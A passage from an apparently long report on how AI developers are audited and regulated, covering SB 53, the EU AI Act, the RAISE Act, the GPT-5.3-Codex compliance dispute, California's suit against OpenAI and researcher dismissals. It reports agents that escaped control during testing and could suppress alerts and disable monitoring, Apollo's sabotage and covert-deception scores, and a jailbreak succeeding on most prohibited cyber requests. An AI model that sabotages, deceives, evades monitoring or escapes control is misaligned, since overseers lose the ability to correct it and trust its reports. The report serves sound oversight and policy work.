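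With these powers, officials can get access without the developer's consent. They still cannot ask anyone to build a weapon, so they must rely on the same proxy tasks as other evaluators. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and the public may learn little more than its conclusion.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process, or if they search early for an evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions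 are reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply, and it also chooses the evaluator.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. The law firm Mayer Brown summarizes its main duties in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. The framework duty applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). These companies must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a company that used none can report that.

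The public sees only part of this material. Large developers confidentially submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As CalMatters notes, the summaries, the incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state publishes anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, so an outsider may be unable to tell which company had one.

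The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it also applies when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. For the smallest company with that duty, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That is a loss for auditors, because a near miss can expose a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt.

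New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Unlike SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

| Law | What officials can see | What developers must publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
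| EU AI Act | Documents and, if these are not enough, the model itself | Little about safety tests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A framework, and a report on each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports | A framework | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

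In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

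### Auditing compliance and auditing safety

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework or whether its models are safe. To check the first, she compares the company's records with the framework. Suppose the framework requires the company to spend 40 hours attacking its filters and to fix every fault it finds. With the time sheets and repair logs, she could confirm within days that the company did both, but a longer attack might still break the filters.

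A safety audit needs both the tests described in earlier sections and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

The two audits can reach opposite results. xAI broke its own framework when it released a coding model that exceeded the framework's limit on dishonesty, but nobody showed that the model was dangerous. A company with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance audit every year while selling a model that helps people build weapons. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

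Compliance audits can still expose skipped tests and ignored results, which no query to a model would reveal, and an auditor can do them without handling anything hazardous. But an Illinois audit that covered only compliance would not justify a company's claim that independent auditors had found its models safe.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about compliance and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as "High" in cybersecurity ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. But the model had passed OpenAI's warning tests, so the company could not rule out the ability and chose to be cautious.

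OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the allegation and OpenAI's response.

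OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods (long-range autonomy), as it had clarified in the system card. Proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had indicated that the model lacked this autonomy. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

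OpenAI's defence is weak even if its reading of the framework is right. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. When it was uncertain about the model's cyber ability, it assumed the model had that ability, but it did not do the same for autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argues that a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability should assume the model has it. OpenAI could respond that its proxy tests were evidence of low autonomy, whereas its cyber tests had pointed towards high ability. Whether that is enough depends on how good the proxies are, which an auditor with the test records could assess.

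None of this settles whether the model was safe. Apollo Research tested it for OpenAI and gave it an average score of 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, counting the best of ten attempts at each. GPT-5.2 scored 0.75. Apollo also found low rates of covert deception. The model was therefore good at sabotage but showed little inclination towards it in tests, so it is unclear how much the disputed safeguards would have reduced the risk.

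The safeguards OpenAI did have also had gaps. In ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a single jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8 per cent of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. A compliance auditor might have marked the requirement for misuse safeguards as met, while a safety auditor would have wanted to know how quickly OpenAI could block attacks like this one.

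The California attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling over the release appears to have become public since. If he did bring a case, OpenAI's claim of ambiguity might help it more against a charge of making misleading statements about compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its own framework. SB 53 bans such statements but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California State Assembly analysis describes that exemption only for statements, so a company that sincerely misread its framework might still be penalized for failing to follow it.

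Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can write and change its own plan, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Mowshowitz doubts that the fines matter and says he would not have delayed the release even a day to avoid them. He sees more value in being able to tell the public that a company broke the law. He also points out that the law punishes companies for making good promises and admitting that they have not met them, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

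### What a subpoena and a lawsuit can reveal

Regulators also have powers that predate AI laws. In a joint letter in August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that the test environment in the Hugging Face incident was isolated. They quoted OpenAI's own words to describe the missing safeguards.

According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, on September 29. He sued the company on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety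 Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state says OpenAI otherwise supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said the company had dealt constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

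The state's claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Outsiders can rarely check claims like these about internal process. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand records and question employees under oath, without the limits on interviews that OpenAI set for Apollo. The process could take years, and a judge may keep trade secrets sealed. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

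The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named companies, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person the company misled. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies might matter more than the penalties.

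Lawsuits like this may discourage voluntary disclosure. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's report in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had not reported the same fault would have given the state less evidence. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report such faults and setting lower penalties for those that report early.

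### The White House Accord

On the day California served its subpoena, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. CBS News reports that the accord was described as a "statement of principles" that would voluntarily hold the companies to "robust internal controls". Press accounts at the time also mentioned an external auditor and a board committee. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Trump calling the commitment "morally binding".

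The Accord is voluntary, so an official who doubts a company's controls cannot use it to demand documents or impose a fine. Outside auditors might still produce useful evidence, but only to the extent that the company gives them access and lets them publish. They would be in much the same position as the evaluators developers already invite.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells the public that it has controls it lacks, a state can sue it for deception, as California has done over OpenAI's earlier assurances. The promise would have to be specific enough to be false. A state would find it hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but much easier to prove that the company had not appointed an auditor by a promised date.

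### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can reveal faults that a company has left out of its reports, but they may lose their jobs for it. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment. The company accused them of, among other things, passing material to an outside safety organisation.

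Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had done wrong. He pointed out in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. In an open letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI risponde alle accuse dei tre dipendenti licenziati*, he also suspected the company wanted a pretext to stop working with METR. Wang thought she was dismissed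 because she had opened an executive's email that she was not supposed to access.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust well beyond what they described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The company did not publish details of the breach.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers and OpenAI both have an obvious interest in how people see the dismissals. Opening an executive's email without permission could be a serious offence at any company. OpenAI's statement is too vague to check. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with the researchers but accepts that the company may have legal or ethical reasons not to give details. OpenAI later signed a new agreement with METR, in November, which counts against Balesni's suspicion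 that the company wanted to end the collaboration, but not against the rest of his account.

In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to embed outside evaluators as promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

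Fear of dismissal can weaken an assessment even if the company never intended to silence anyone. In the earlier example of random interviews, the assessor had a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five employees who knew about a gap in a safeguard. If, because of this fear, each of the five had only a 50 per cent chance of mentioning the gap when interviewed, her chance of hearing about it would fall to 41 per cent.

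A developer could reassure its staff by giving them a written list of what they may share with each evaluator and naming someone who can quickly approve anything else. Its contract with each evaluator could also forbid it from punishing employees who answer the evaluator's questions in good faith.

### Limits of whistleblower protection

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law. METR is neither a regulator nor the employer of OpenAI's staff, so the law would not clearly protect an OpenAI employee who took a concern to METR. The employee would have much better protection reporting it to the attorney general.

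The law also leaves out many people who might notice a problem. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes safety researchers. Legislators removed contractors from an earlier version, so the law would not cover a contractor who grades a model's answers about weapons, even though she might be the first to see that a filter had failed.

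Protection from retaliation doesn't prevent an employer from dismissing someone for an unrelated reason. An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps employees, but someone who mishandled unrelated documents around the same time could still lose.

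Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, though anonymity is limited when only a few people know about a fault. Employees' reports are exempt from the public records law, so a report can lead to an investigation without the public learning what it contained. An evaluator could ask how many internal reports a company has received and what it did about them, without asking who made them.

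### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Developers currently choose who evaluates them. Even METR, which is funded by donations rather than fees, depends on developers for access. Donors also have preferences, and those who worry about AI may be more eager to fund alarming findings than reassuring ones.

Financial auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay their fees. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but directors independent of management must appoint them. The Act also restricts the consulting work auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It created a board that inspects audit firms and is funded by fees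 on the companies and on brokers.

AI evaluation has few of these protections. A financial auditor works to established accounting rules and can refuse to approve a listed company's accounts, and the company needs that approval by law. An AI evaluator usually has to negotiate access first and has no agreed standard for a pass. The comparison therefore offers little support for letting AI companies hire their own safety auditors without similar rules. It works better for compliance audits, which are closer to bookkeeping than to predicting whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

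*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives better evidence on payment. It reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had normally chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

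The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from separate payment. The auditors were measuring pollution, which a second person can check with the same equipment. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for weapons uplift, and rechecking a safety evaluation would take far longer.

AI regulators could charge developers a levy and use it to pay evaluators whom the regulators select. After Enron, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed a different model, in which companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and the insurer hires the auditor. The insurer would want an accurate audit because it would have to pay for mistakes. This would be harder to arrange for AI, because a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay.

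The cost of a levy would be modest. Two laboratory trials a year, at the 2025 trial's price of $1.9 million each, would cost $3.8 million, less than 1 per cent of the revenue of a company just large enough for SB 53's framework duty. A shortage of qualified people is a bigger problem. Random assignment works when many auditors can do the job, but few organisations can judge evidence about biological weapons, and some of those already have ties to the developers. A regulator could start by paying these evaluators from the levy and publishing their past work for each company, then assign them at random once there are enough.
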